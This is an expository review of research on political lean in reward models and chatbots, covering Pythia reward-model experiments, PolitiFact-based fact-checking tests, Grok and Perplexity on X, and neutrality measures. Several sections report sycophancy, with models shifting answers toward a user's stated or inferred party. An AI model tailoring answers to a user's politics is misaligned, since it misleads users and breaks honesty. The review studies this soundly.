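The simplest explanation is hidden political content in the training sets, and the researchers put more effort into ruling this out than any other explanation. They found, for example, a science question about the main cause of recent global warming, with "human actions" as the answer. A reward model trained on many such questions might well favour left-leaning statements about the climate. But the researchers found few of them and removed those, and a separate search with GPT-3.5 also found very little political content.

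Style is another possible explanation for the political lean. If false statements in the training data often contained words such as "not", and right-leaning statements did too, a reward model could learn to penalize the word instead of the falsehood. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a much simpler model that used only single words and sequences of two or three words. It showed a similar lean on the statements written by GPT-4 and Gemini, so style may explain that result. On the other three data sets, its lean was not clearly related to that of the reward models. The test would miss subtler features of style, such as an academic tone, that short sequences of words do not capture.

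A third explanation is that the lean came from the Pythia models. A reward model starts as a language model that has learned which kinds of text resemble each other. Training on facts teaches it to give high scores to text that resembles the true examples. If left-leaning statements already resembled reliable sources more closely, they would score higher too, even though no training item mentioned politics. Yoon Kim, a computer scientist at MIT who was not involved in the work, told MIT News that language models learn "entangled" representations, which can produce this kind of side effect.

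Fulay and colleagues did not test this explanation, but later work makes it more plausible. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) classified about 175,000 documents from the Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models. They labelled 4.46% as left-leaning and 1.75% as right-leaning, a ratio of 2.55 to 1. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the training data of three model families correlated strongly (0.88) with the positions the models took. However, a correlation over eight issues does not show that the documents caused the models' positions, and counting left-leaning documents does not show whether models associate them with truth.

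Experiments on other values show that a base model can influence the values of a reward model built on it. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on identical preference data, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Those built on Llama gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, while those built on Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships. In an existing pair of reward models that shared preference data, the Llama-based model gave "Freedom" its top score as an answer to what the greatest thing ever is, and the Gemma-based model gave its top score to "Love".

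The gap between the Llama and Gemma models largely closed after training on about 100,000 preference pairs, but both still differed from models built on Alibaba's Qwen. Fulay and colleagues estimate that they trained each of their models for only 10 to 30 minutes, so the Pythia models' initial associations had little time to fade. Christian and colleagues did not measure party politics, so their result shows that inheritance is possible, but not that it caused this particular lean.

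Researchers disagree about how much models lean politically before alignment training (preference training and the related steps after pretraining). Ceron and colleagues found that the link between data and positions was already present in most base models, but *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that alignment training introduces the partisan pattern or greatly amplifies it. The three base models in that study gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers, while the versions trained to follow instructions were as consistent as strong partisans.

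Both findings could be right. A base model might give left-leaning answers slightly more than half the time, and training might raise that to nearly always. The preference data could also push in the same direction. Ceron and colleagues counted 4.46 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the DPO training data for OLMo 3, an open model.

### Facts and values in the same statements

The most politically charged explanation is that the left-leaning statements were more often true. A reward model that had learned to recognise truth would then accurately score them higher, without breaching error parity. Fulay and colleagues did not test this either, and their statements are poorly suited to testing it because they mix facts with values.

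Some of the statements are purely about values, such as one that marriage should only be between a man and a woman. Others combine a factual prediction with a judgement. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that investment in clean energy will create jobs, and the right-leaning one is that subsidies distort the market and waste taxpayers' money. A subsidy can create jobs and still be wasteful, so both statements could be correct. A higher score for either one is therefore not necessarily an error or a sign of accuracy.

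The results by topic give some reason to doubt that truth explains the lean. The scientific evidence supports one side most clearly on the causes of climate change, so a reward model that recognised truth should lean furthest left there. But the models trained on truth leaned more than three times as far on labour unions as on climate change. This is weak evidence, because small Pythia models may know little climate science and many of the climate statements may concern policy. To settle this, researchers would have to separate the factual claims from the value judgements, mark each factual claim true or false, and check whether the lean persisted on the value judgements alone.

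The test statements could also be at fault, since a language model wrote them all. Fulay and colleagues read samples and found no statements labeled with the wrong political side. They also had a small Gemma model classify every statement. On average, it gave the left-leaning statements an 81% probability of being liberal, but gave the right-leaning ones only a 65% probability of being conservative. Some right-leaning statements made conservative points in liberal language, such as one about parents' freedom to choose early education that suited their values. The two sets of statements may therefore differ in how naturally they express their side's views, and that difference could affect a reward model's scores.

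The experiment shows that training a reward model on undisputed facts does not make its scores politically balanced. This is a warning to developers who hope to remove a slant by training on items with known answers. The experiment does not establish that developers must trade truthfulness against freedom from bias, a possibility MIT News raises. It also does not show that the models made more mistakes on claims that favour the right, because nobody marked the political statements as true or false.

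### Whose opinions reward models match

A reward model that scores left-leaning statements higher does not necessarily match liberals' opinions best. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven open reward models score every answer option for 493 of the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues had collected. Elle then converted the scores into probabilities and compared these with the answers of 60 groups of survey respondents.

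The seven models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but their rankings of the groups they matched best were largely similar. The average correlation between these rankings was 0.67 for all groups together and 0.83 for political parties. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best. People who described their party as "Other" and people with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high, while people with more extreme political views ranked low.

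These are almost the opposite of the groups that Santurkar and colleagues found for text-davinci-003. The conversion to probabilities may be one reason. If a reward model gives four options similar scores, each gets a probability of around 25%, which matches the groups whose members are most divided. The pretrained models that Santurkar and colleagues tested also matched low-income groups best. With nearly even probabilities, a reward model could score the left-leaning option slightly higher on most questions, as in the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, and still match a divided group better than committed liberals.

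Preference training can then magnify that slight difference, so a reward model's apparent opinions may be a poor guide to those of a language model trained with it. Elle studied only reward models and did not train any language models with them.

Elle also tried to steer the reward models by describing a group in the prompt or asking for answers from a member of that group. These instructions had very small effects, and most models matched a group better without them. A developer probably can't make a reward model represent conservatives or liberals just by naming them in the prompt.

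### Models trained on liberal and conservative ratings

The most direct way to see how annotators' politics affects a model is to vary the annotators, which none of these studies did. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied them in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, using 1,095 participants from the United States and Germany. Each participant read five answers to prompts about gender and rated them for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in all. A model without safety training had written the answers, so that some would be offensive.

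After controlling for country, gender, age and ethnicity, conservatives rated the answers 27–28% higher than liberals did for sensitivity and emotional awareness. Ratings of toxicity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness did not differ significantly by politics. Annotators also often disagreed with others who shared their politics. Chance-corrected agreement about toxicity was only 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, so knowing an annotator's politics would not have helped much in predicting their rating.

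The team then used DPO to train separate models on equal numbers of liberal and conservative ratings of emotional awareness, and repeated this with seven base models. On GPT-4o-mini's scoring, models trained on liberals' ratings were about five percentage points higher on emotional awareness and did not differ significantly in toxicity. Annotators' politics therefore influenced the trained models, but the effect was small and limited to the quality the annotators had rated.

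Ali and colleagues call the higher score an improvement, but that depends on the judge, GPT-4o-mini. Liberals had been stricter about what counted as emotionally aware. If GPT-4o-mini applied a similar standard, models trained on liberals' ratings would score higher for that reason alone. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, but the experts may have applied the same standard. A fuller test would have had conservatives and liberals rate both sets of models.

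The study also compared five ways of handling disagreement, using the toxicity ratings. All five made the models less toxic:

| How the developers used conflicting ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
| Took the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Used one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only answers on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

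Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. Their figures suggest a narrower reading, because averaging the ratings did nearly as well as keeping every one. An average reduces the disagreement to one number but preserves how far the raters leaned, which a majority vote discards. The methods also used different amounts of data, a problem shared by the sortition-weighted training of Sana and colleagues. Requiring full agreement discarded most of the data, because raters disagreed in about 85% of cases.

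The experiment is only indirect evidence about factual questions, because it measured tone and bias, and no participant had to decide whether a claim was true.

### Changing the reward directly

Instead of recruiting different annotators, researchers can change the reward and leave everything else alone. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward from 329 separately scored items, which they derived from the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. One item scored how far an answer argued for a liberal position, and another did the same for conservative positions. The procedure for changing a model's politics was simple:

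1. A language model wrote several candidate answers to each political question and scored them on the items in use.
2. The researchers added up the scores, giving each item a weight.
3. They raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount, or did the reverse.
4. They trained the model on the highest-scoring answer to each question.

The experiment used three open models with 12 to 20 billion parameters and 2,000 questions on 25 American political topics. Training moved all three models in the intended direction, including on topics it had left out. The range between the most liberal and most conservative settings was comparable to the range among existing models from different developers. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed broadly stable, though some of the trained models fell below their starting point.

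Gaebler and colleagues showed that the reward can cause a model's political lean, which the comparison by Santurkar and colleagues could not show. They also showed that a lean learned on some topics spreads to others. If annotators' labels were slanted on immigration, a developer might find the effects in answers about healthcare. But they measured lean by asking another language model whether an answer would appeal more to liberals or conservatives. They did not check whether answers to contested factual questions became less accurate.

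In a second experiment, the researchers put a known bias into the labels. The task was to recommend one of two jobs, and they switched a growing share of the labels to favour gender stereotypes. As this share rose, language models trained with ordinary reward models made more stereotyped job recommendations, and their film recommendations became more stereotyped too. With the itemised reward, the recommendations hardly changed.

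The itemised reward resisted the bias because it could penalise unequal treatment of men and women but had no item for favouring one sex. It would probably protect less against party bias, because it has separate items for liberal and conservative argument, and labels slanted towards one party could increase the weight on that party's item. A developer could at least see the change in the weights and correct it, which is much harder with an ordinary reward model.

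The experiments by Ali and colleagues and by Gaebler and colleagues make it likely that partisan labels on factual claims would influence a model's verdicts. Neither team trained models on liberals' and conservatives' verdicts about the same claims, so the size of that influence is unknown.

### What alignment training leaves behind

A model can give politically balanced answers and still contain the information needed to give partisan ones. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) looked for such information in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B by comparing the internal states of the base version with those of the "Instruct" version, which had gone through alignment training.

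Each layer of a language model represents text as a long list of numbers. In earlier work on the Instruct version, Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a weighted sum of these numbers that separated Republicans from Democrats. In about 93% of pairs with one tweet from each party, the Republican's tweet had the higher sum. Tam calls the weights the partisan direction and the sum a partisan score, with positive scores on the Republican side.

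Tam then gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences to complete, on subjects from abortion and the Vietnam War to evolution and how to cook a steak. The base version's partisan scores ran from −0.5 to 1.253, a range of 1.753. The Instruct version's scores ran from −0.011 to 0.388, a range less than a quarter as wide. A few unusual prompts can inflate a range, but the standard deviation also fell, from 0.235 to 0.07.

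The base and Instruct versions also produced different text. When the sentence began with the Heritage Foundation, the base version continued in the organisation's voice, praising free enterprise and limited government. The Instruct version described it as a conservative think tank and listed its positions. On abortion, the base version argued for access as a right, while the Instruct version called the topic complex and set out arguments on both sides. Tam reports that all the Instruct version's political answers were balanced in this way, but Tam did not score them for correctness.

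To find out what had happened to the partisan information, Tam broke the models' internal states down into thousands of features, each active for a particular kind of text. Five features corresponded to recognisable partisan content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. Across the 84 prompts, these five were sometimes active in the base version but never in the Instruct version. Tam then added some features while the models were writing. With the anti-Biden feature added, the base version called federal diversity programmes "a joke", but the Instruct version still described them neutrally.

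Tam concludes from this that alignment training cut the connection between partisan information and the model's output without deleting the information. "Cut" may be too strong, because in the earlier work, steering the Instruct version along the whole partisan direction reversed its stances and led it to invent political authorities. In the new experiment, adding a single partisan feature at full strength moved the partisan score by less than 1.5, compared with 12 for the whole direction. The Instruct version may just need stronger steering than the base version.

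Tam acknowledges another weakness in the comparison between the two versions. The partisan direction came from the Instruct version, and the same weights may not measure partisanship as well in the base version. The base version's text usually matched its scores, but a proper comparison would have derived a separate direction from each version. The reduction in range is therefore less certain than the change in the text, which readers can see directly.

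Tam also questions earlier findings of a left lean because many came from tests that force a model to agree or disagree. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) treats the number of studies reporting such a lean as convincing evidence that it exists. That number is less persuasive if many of the studies share a format that rules out balanced answers. The experiments on reward models do not require a model to agree or disagree, but they also compare a left-leaning statement with a right-leaning one, with no option in between.

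The analysis of Llama 3.1 8B shows that balanced answers are not enough to establish that training has removed partisan information. Because it covers only one small model, it cannot show how common this is or whether larger models behave the same way. It also cannot show which part of the training was responsible, because Meta combined example answers, selection of the model's best answers and DPO. Researchers outside the companies cannot repeat the analysis on models such as ChatGPT or Claude, whose internal states are not public.

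If the partisan information remains, it could affect the model's answers when a user reveals a party preference during a long conversation. Tam considers this a practical danger, because a model that is good at inferring what its user wants to hear could give Democrats and Republicans different answers to the same question. The 84 prompts contained no information about the user, so they could not be used to test whether this happens.

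## Tests of the factual verdicts that released models give

Outside researchers can test products such as ChatGPT and Claude by asking about claims that fact-checkers have already judged and marking the answers. These tests have measured how often models are wrong, but they provide much less evidence about which party the errors favour. Some figures that people cite as proof of bias could not prove it, however carefully they were collected.

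### Counting rulings and counting errors

Suppose two parties, the North Party and the South Party, each make 100 factual claims. Thirty of the North Party's claims and 50 of the South Party's are false. A model judges all 200 and is right about 90% of each party's true claims and 90% of its false ones.

| | North Party | South Party |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that the model calls false | 27 of 30 | 45 of 50 |
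| True claims that the model calls false | 7 of 70 | 5 of 50 |
| All claims that the model calls false | 34 | 50 |
| Errors of both kinds | 10 | 10 |

The model makes ten errors about each party, so it has error parity. It does not have verdict parity, because it rejects 50 of the South Party's claims and only 34 of the North Party's. A newspaper that counted only the verdicts could truthfully report that the model rejects the South Party's claims 47% more often.

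A biased model could produce the same count. Suppose each party had made only 30 false claims, and the model caught 27 from each. Suppose it also wrongly rejected seven of the North Party's 70 true claims, as before, but 23 of the South Party's. It would again reject 34 claims from the North and 50 from the South, but it would now make ten errors about the North Party and 26 about the South. A tester therefore cannot detect bias from a count of rulings without also knowing which claims were false.

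One party's supporters can still have a grievance when the error totals for both parties are equal. In the table, the model is wrong in 7 of its 34 rejections of North Party claims (21%) and 5 of its 50 rejections of South Party claims (10%). North Party supporters who looked only at rejections would find about twice the error rate for their party's claims, although the model treats both parties' claims in exactly the same way.

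*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* reports that X's Community Notes programme flagged 131% more posts by Republicans than by Democrats. Republicans do not substantially outnumber Democrats on X, so the number of users in each party does not explain the gap. But the count alone is not enough to tell whether Republicans' posts were less accurate or received more scrutiny.

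### Models and the PolitiFact archive

PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, has rated politicians' statements and viral posts since 2007. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on claims from PolitiFact's archive. Its main results cover 6,137 claims. Each model was given a claim and the name of its source, and could either choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, which run from "true" to "pants on fire" for ridiculous falsehoods, or answer that it did not have enough information.

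Most of the models had to rely on what they had learned in training, while a few could search the web. The team then repeated the test with a program that searched 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave the model the six most similar to the claim. The table shows how often some of the models chose exactly the same label as PolitiFact.

| Model | Without summaries | With six summaries |
|---|---|---|
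| Llama 3.2 3B | 20% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with web search | 29% | 83% |
| o1, a reasoning model | 42% | 87% |
| GPT-4o Search | 77% | 92% |

PolitiFact labelled 1,931 of the claims "false", so a program that always answered "false" would have scored 31%, more than GPT-4o did. But the marking was strict, and a model got no credit for answering "true" when PolitiFact had said "mostly true". Professional fact-checkers often disagree with each other too. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may well score higher.

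Web search helped OpenAI's models a great deal but did not help Google's. GPT-4o Search cited at least one web page in 64% of its answers, while the Gemini models almost never cited any.

The highest scores mostly measure whether a model can find PolitiFact's answer. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the six for 98% of claims. Even without the summaries, GPT-4o Search linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its answers. Finding the verdict helps people who want to know what fact-checkers concluded, but it reveals little about how a model would judge a claim that nobody has checked. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, avoids this problem by asking Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT models about a claim just before it publishes its own article. It found multiple errors. Some models wrongly said that footage came from Iran or Israel,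 and some said that AI-generated political banners were real.

Copying verdicts also matters for neutrality. If PolitiFact were stricter with one party, a model that copied its labels would be too, and a test that used those labels as the ground truth would record almost no errors on either party's claims.

DeVerna and colleagues did not report errors by party. PolitiFact's archive records who made each claim, and the study's data are public, so another team could calculate error rates for statements by Democratic and Republican politicians. Facebook posts and viral images are not attributed to a party, so the team would have to exclude them or classify them by hand. PolitiFact also chooses which claims to check, so its archive is not a random sample of what either party says.

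DeVerna and colleagues measured the political leaning of the websites that OpenAI's search models cited. They scored each site by who had shared it on Twitter, from −1 (only Democrats) to +1 (only Republicans). The models mostly cited sites with high reliability ratings and audiences that leaned Democratic, even after the researchers excluded PolitiFact, which scores about −0.3. However, these scores describe a site's audience, and a site that mostly Democrats share can still be accurate. The researchers cannot tell whether the pattern comes from the model, the search tool, or a link between accuracy and political leaning among the sources.

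Naming the source of each claim may also have influenced the verdicts. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes an experiment in which four AI systems agreed less with policy statements when the prompt attributed them to "a person from China". In the most extreme example, agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to zero. A tester could check for a similar party effect by presenting the same claim once under a Democrat's name and once under a Republican's. This would test equal treatment directly, even if the tester didn't know whether the claim was true.

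### True claims that models reject

Fact-checkers concentrate on falsehoods, so sets of claims drawn from their work usually contain far more false claims than true ones. This imbalance can hide a model's poor performance on true claims. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used GPT-5.4 mini to score how misleading 2,159 PolitiFact claims were, and counted those above a threshold as false. The model correctly classified 92% of the false or mostly false claims but only 52% of the true or mostly true ones.

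These rates imply that the model was right about 89% of the time overall, because 9% of the claims were true or mostly true. On an even mix of true and false claims, it would be right only about 72% of the time. The full-sized model, with its own threshold, did better on true claims. It cleared 66% of them and caught 91% of the false ones. The tester can partly choose the balance between the two kinds of mistake, since raising the threshold would clear more true claims but let more false ones through.

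A model that rejects too many true claims can break error parity without treating the parties differently. If GPT-5.4 mini's rates applied to the claims of the two imaginary parties, it would make about 36 errors about the North Party and 28 about the South. The North Party has more errors because it makes more true claims, which are the ones this model tends to get wrong. The totals alone could be mistaken for evidence of bias against the North. It is more informative to report, for each party, the share of true claims that the model rejects and the share of false claims that it accepts, which are the same for both parties in this example.

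A test that contains only false claims cannot show whether a chatbot also rejects true ones. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. All ten claims in the test were false, so a chatbot that denied everything would have had a perfect score. Ten claims are also too few to compare results by party.

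### Grok and Perplexity on X

Users of X can ask Grok (Elon Musk's chatbot) or Perplexity (an AI search engine) whether a post is true by tagging the bot in a reply. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected about 1.67 million such requests in English from February to September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of people who asked Perplexity. Supporters of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans.

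Both bots were more likely to rate a post as inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account. As with the 34 and 50 rejections in the invented example, either an accurate model or a biased one could produce this gap. Some evidence favours accuracy. The bots compete and have politically different users, yet they showed the same pattern, and Renault and colleagues note that professional fact-checkers and crowds did too in earlier work. But the bots may have learned from much the same text, including the fact-checkers' own articles, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be. Users also chose which posts to ask about. If they asked about only the most dubious Republican posts but a wider range of Democratic ones, the gap would appear even if the parties' posts were equally accurate overall.

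The two bots gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had judged. On 13.6%, one called the post true and the other called it false. The verdict a person gets can therefore depend a good deal on which bot they ask, and their political party helps predict which bot they will ask.

Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) gives later figures from the same project. On 188 posts, the Grok-3 model agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%), though that level of agreement is not a demanding standard.

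Even 188 posts are too few to compare errors by party with any confidence. A study would need nearly 400 posts from each party to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 40% and 50%.

Wack and Warren took a 10% random sample of requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and used a small Claude model to classify the replies. Grok rated 19,042 posts either true or false, and 51.4% of those ratings were "true". As a check, they gave 600 of the requests to Perplexity's model. In the cases it could resolve, its verdicts matched 84% of Grok's "true" ratings and 80% of its "false" ones, so Grok was not simply approving or rejecting everything. Agreement between the bots in 2025 was much lower, at 52.6%, but that figure covered finer ratings as well as plain true or false. The nearly even split suggests that people ask Grok about true posts far more often than most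 fact-checkers' archives would imply, which makes wrongly rejected true claims more important in practice.

Only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. Users who saw a verdict against their own side would therefore often have no source to check. Renault and colleagues found in a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans that the bots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, but Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew they came from Grok.

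### Whether the answer depends on who asks

A model could have error parity on average and still give Democrats and Republicans different answers to the same question. Kearney, Binns and Gal (*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, 2025) tested whether signs of a user's identity change a model's answers about politicised facts. They used ChatGPT to help write 132 yes-or-no questions, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent. Before each question, they inserted one of 8,011 real conversations from PRISM, the data set that Sana and colleagues used for their lottery panels. They measured the probability that Meta's Llama 3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B gave to "yes" and "no".

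Asked the same questions, both models gave more conservative answers after conversations with older people, and more liberal ones after conversations with women than after conversations with men. Their answers were also more liberal for Hispanic users and more conservative for Black users than for White users. Most Black participants in PRISM come from Africa, so the result for Black users may not apply to Black Americans. The two models usually shifted in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.81 across identities.

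The average shifts were small. For gender and ethnicity, the charts show differences of around 0.1 or less in log odds, and a difference of 0.1 would raise a 50% chance of answering "yes" only to 52.5%. Even differences this small can be statistically significant with thousands of conversations.

Kearney and colleagues measured whether answers were consistent, not whether they were correct. But if a question has one right answer, a model whose answer probabilities change with the user's identity must be less accurate for some people than for others. Some questions, such as whether bans on assault weapons significantly reduce mass shootings, are harder to mark because a bare "yes" or "no" leaves out real uncertainty. The conversations differed in topic as well as writing style, and some users may have stated their identity outright. PRISM does not record American party loyalty, so the experiment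 could not compare Democrats with Republicans.

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) varied the user's stated party, but they used opinion questions. They gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 500 Pew survey questions with the largest partisan gaps. Some prompts contained only the question. Others began with a sentence in which the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat or a conservative Republican and asked for the model's view.

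| Who asks | Share of questions on which the answer was closer to Democrats' answers |
|---|---|
| A self-described progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| No stated identity | 70–77% |
| A self-described conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The Republican introduction moved answers much further than the Democratic one. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that a bare survey question already leads models to expect a left-leaning audience. When they asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time even when the person had stated no identity. This explanation is plausible, though what a model reports about its expectations may not match the process that produces its answers. The introduction "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could also be read as a request to answer as a conservative Republican, in which case part of the shift came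 from following an instruction rather than from flattery.

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues gave ten models invented biographies of the user before asking about policy (*Framing the Narrative*, 2026). Describing the user as liberal or conservative moved the models' positions towards that side and had a larger effect than the user's race, gender, age or education. Neither experiment shows that a model will change a factual verdict as readily as an opinion, since a false factual answer conflicts with what the model has learned in a way that a different opinion does not.

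A chatbot may have learned a user's party from earlier conversations, though few people state it when they ask a question. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers entered partisan statements into ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions and found that it adapted its answers on other topics to the politics it had inferred. Without any such information, its answers were most similar to those it gave left-leaning users.

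The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a preliminary report from Princeton, used the accounts of real users instead of invented ones. In the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections, 160 ChatGPT users in five states installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT each election question four times in their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Some questions were largely factual, such as how tariffs had affected the country, while others asked for voting advice. Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told whether memory was on.

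On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own side, which is less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The slant came mainly from what the answers emphasised, and the sources and tone hardly changed. The judges found that ChatGPT gave an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on.

These figures measure the slant of answers, not their accuracy. ChatGPT could stress higher prices when a Democrat asks about tariffs and protected jobs when a Republican asks, and both answers could be accurate. The scores also depend on what the AI judges count as neutral, though a constant bias in the judges would largely cancel out because the study compares answers to the same person with memory on and off. Even with memory off, ChatGPT often still has access to the person's name and rough location, so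 the comparison may understate how far it adapts to its users.

The Princeton effect is much smaller than the shifts that Törnberg and Schimmel found. Their prompts stated a party immediately before an opinion question and required a choice from a list, while the Princeton users had left scattered clues in old conversations and received full written answers. But individual shifts can be larger than the average, as when one Democrat in Michigan received an answer rated 0 with memory off and one rated −3 with memory on.

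### How the format of the question changes the result

As Tam objected, many tests that found a left lean forced the model to choose an answer. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues cite 2024 work by Röttger and others as evidence that a model's apparent politics depends on the response format, the wording and the context. Few people make a chatbot pick from a fixed set of answers, so a forced choice can reveal a preference that rarely appears in ordinary use.

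The Washington Post revived this dispute in June 2026 by testing several models on more than two dozen policy questions. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reported whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in nearly every answer, while Google's Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in the other 57%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

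The Post had limited the models' answers to 30 words, which critics said left too little room to present two sides. When one critic repeated the test on GPT-5.5, the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell from about 80% to 62% without the word limit, and to 34% without any of the Post's instructions. It fell to 16% after the critic also removed questions such as whether the United States should conquer territory, on which the supposedly right-wing answer had little support even among Republicans.

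A longer format made GPT-5.5 much more likely to mention both sides, but AI judges still found at least some preference for the left in 73% of the longer answers that remained.

The wording of a question can affect free-text answers. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues replaced politically loaded terms with their opposites, for example "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants". This reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs in seven models with public weights, compared with 4.2% in three commercial models. They also built political assumptions into the questions, such as that immigration strains public services, which affected free-text answers particularly strongly. Some of that effect may be reasonable, since the opposing versions of a question raised different considerations.

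All these tests concern policy. On a settled factual question, a format that encourages two-sided answers could make a model less accurate.

The answer format also affects how accurate a model's factual verdicts appear. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3 matched PolitiFact nearly 70% of the time when it could choose only true or false. When it could choose from all six of PolitiFact's labels, its accuracy ranged from 10% for "true" claims to 47% for "mostly true" ones.

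How a tester treats undecided answers can matter even more. Grok gave a mixed verdict on 20% of the posts it answered in Wack and Warren's data. Perplexity's model could resolve 167 of a sample of these posts, and it rated 100 of them accurate. If a model called one party's true claims "true" and the other's "mixed", a tester who counted only true and false verdicts would miss the bias. Testers also code mixed answers less reliably. Two people who classified 100 of Grok's replies agreed on 84% overall, but on 99% of those that both had called true or false.

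### What the tests can show about preference training

A released model's verdict depends on its pretraining as well as its preference training. It can also depend on web pages, if the product retrieves them, and on system instructions, which are hidden text that the developer usually adds to guide the model's behavior. A slanted verdict could come from any of these, and a slant in one could cancel a slant in another.

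Retrieval can greatly change a model's verdicts. GPT-4o matched PolitiFact on 27% of claims without a search tool, while GPT-4o Search matched it on 77%. Products also retrieve from different sources. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real chatbot conversations, Grok cited posts on X more than three times as often as Wikipedia, while Perplexity drew on a wider and more encyclopedic range of sources. The two may therefore disagree about a politician's claim simply because they retrieved different pages.

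System instructions also matter. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces the instructions Grok 4 received from its developer. On subjective political questions, they allowed the model to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer or a particular format and take a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" instead. Researchers who use a model through its developer's API may not get the product's instructions or tools. Renault and colleagues found that versions of Grok accessed through the API agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, so their results for the bot cannot reflect preference training alone.

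The shift towards the user's stated politics is the finding most plausibly linked to preference training. Annotators tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training can reward a model for matching its user's likely beliefs. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest this explanation, as do Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, though the latter stress that their design cannot identify the cause. Pretraining could produce a similar shift without any annotators, because text that begins with a conservative introducing themselves usually continues with conservative opinions. ChatGPT's memory, a separate feature, determines how much information the model has about the user.

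To isolate the effect of preference training, a tester would need versions of the same model from immediately before and after it, with identical instructions and no web search. The tester would have both versions judge the same true and false claims from each party, then compare how often they rejected true claims and accepted false ones for each party. Repeating the questions with a Democratic and a Republican user would show whether the training had made verdicts depend more on who was asking. Outsiders cannot run this test on ChatGPT or Claude because they have no access to the earlier versions, but they could run it on an open model whose developers had published the version from just before preference training.

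## Whether both sides accept the same answer

When researchers mark a model's verdicts against an answer key, one side may reject the key. Several research teams and companies avoid this problem by judging the whole answer instead. Some ask people on each side of an issue whether they approve of the answer or find it slanted. Others give a language model a list of faults to look for. These methods suit questions of value, which have no answer key, but are harder to apply to contested facts.

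### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues, who define neutrality by equal approval, call the answer they want the point of maximum equal approval. Finding it takes three steps:

1. People on each side of an issue rate every candidate answer.
2. The researchers discard an answer if another one does better with one side and at least as well with the other. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, where neither side's approval can rise without lowering the other's.
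3. From the frontier, the researchers choose the answer with the smallest gap between the two sides.

In symbols, the chosen answer is the y in P(x) with the smallest value of

|s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

where x is the user's prompt, y is an answer, P(x) is the frontier, and s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval scores.

The second step is necessary because a small gap is easy to achieve. A model that refused to discuss politics might annoy both sides equally. But almost any useful answer would please both sides more, so the refusal would not be on the frontier.

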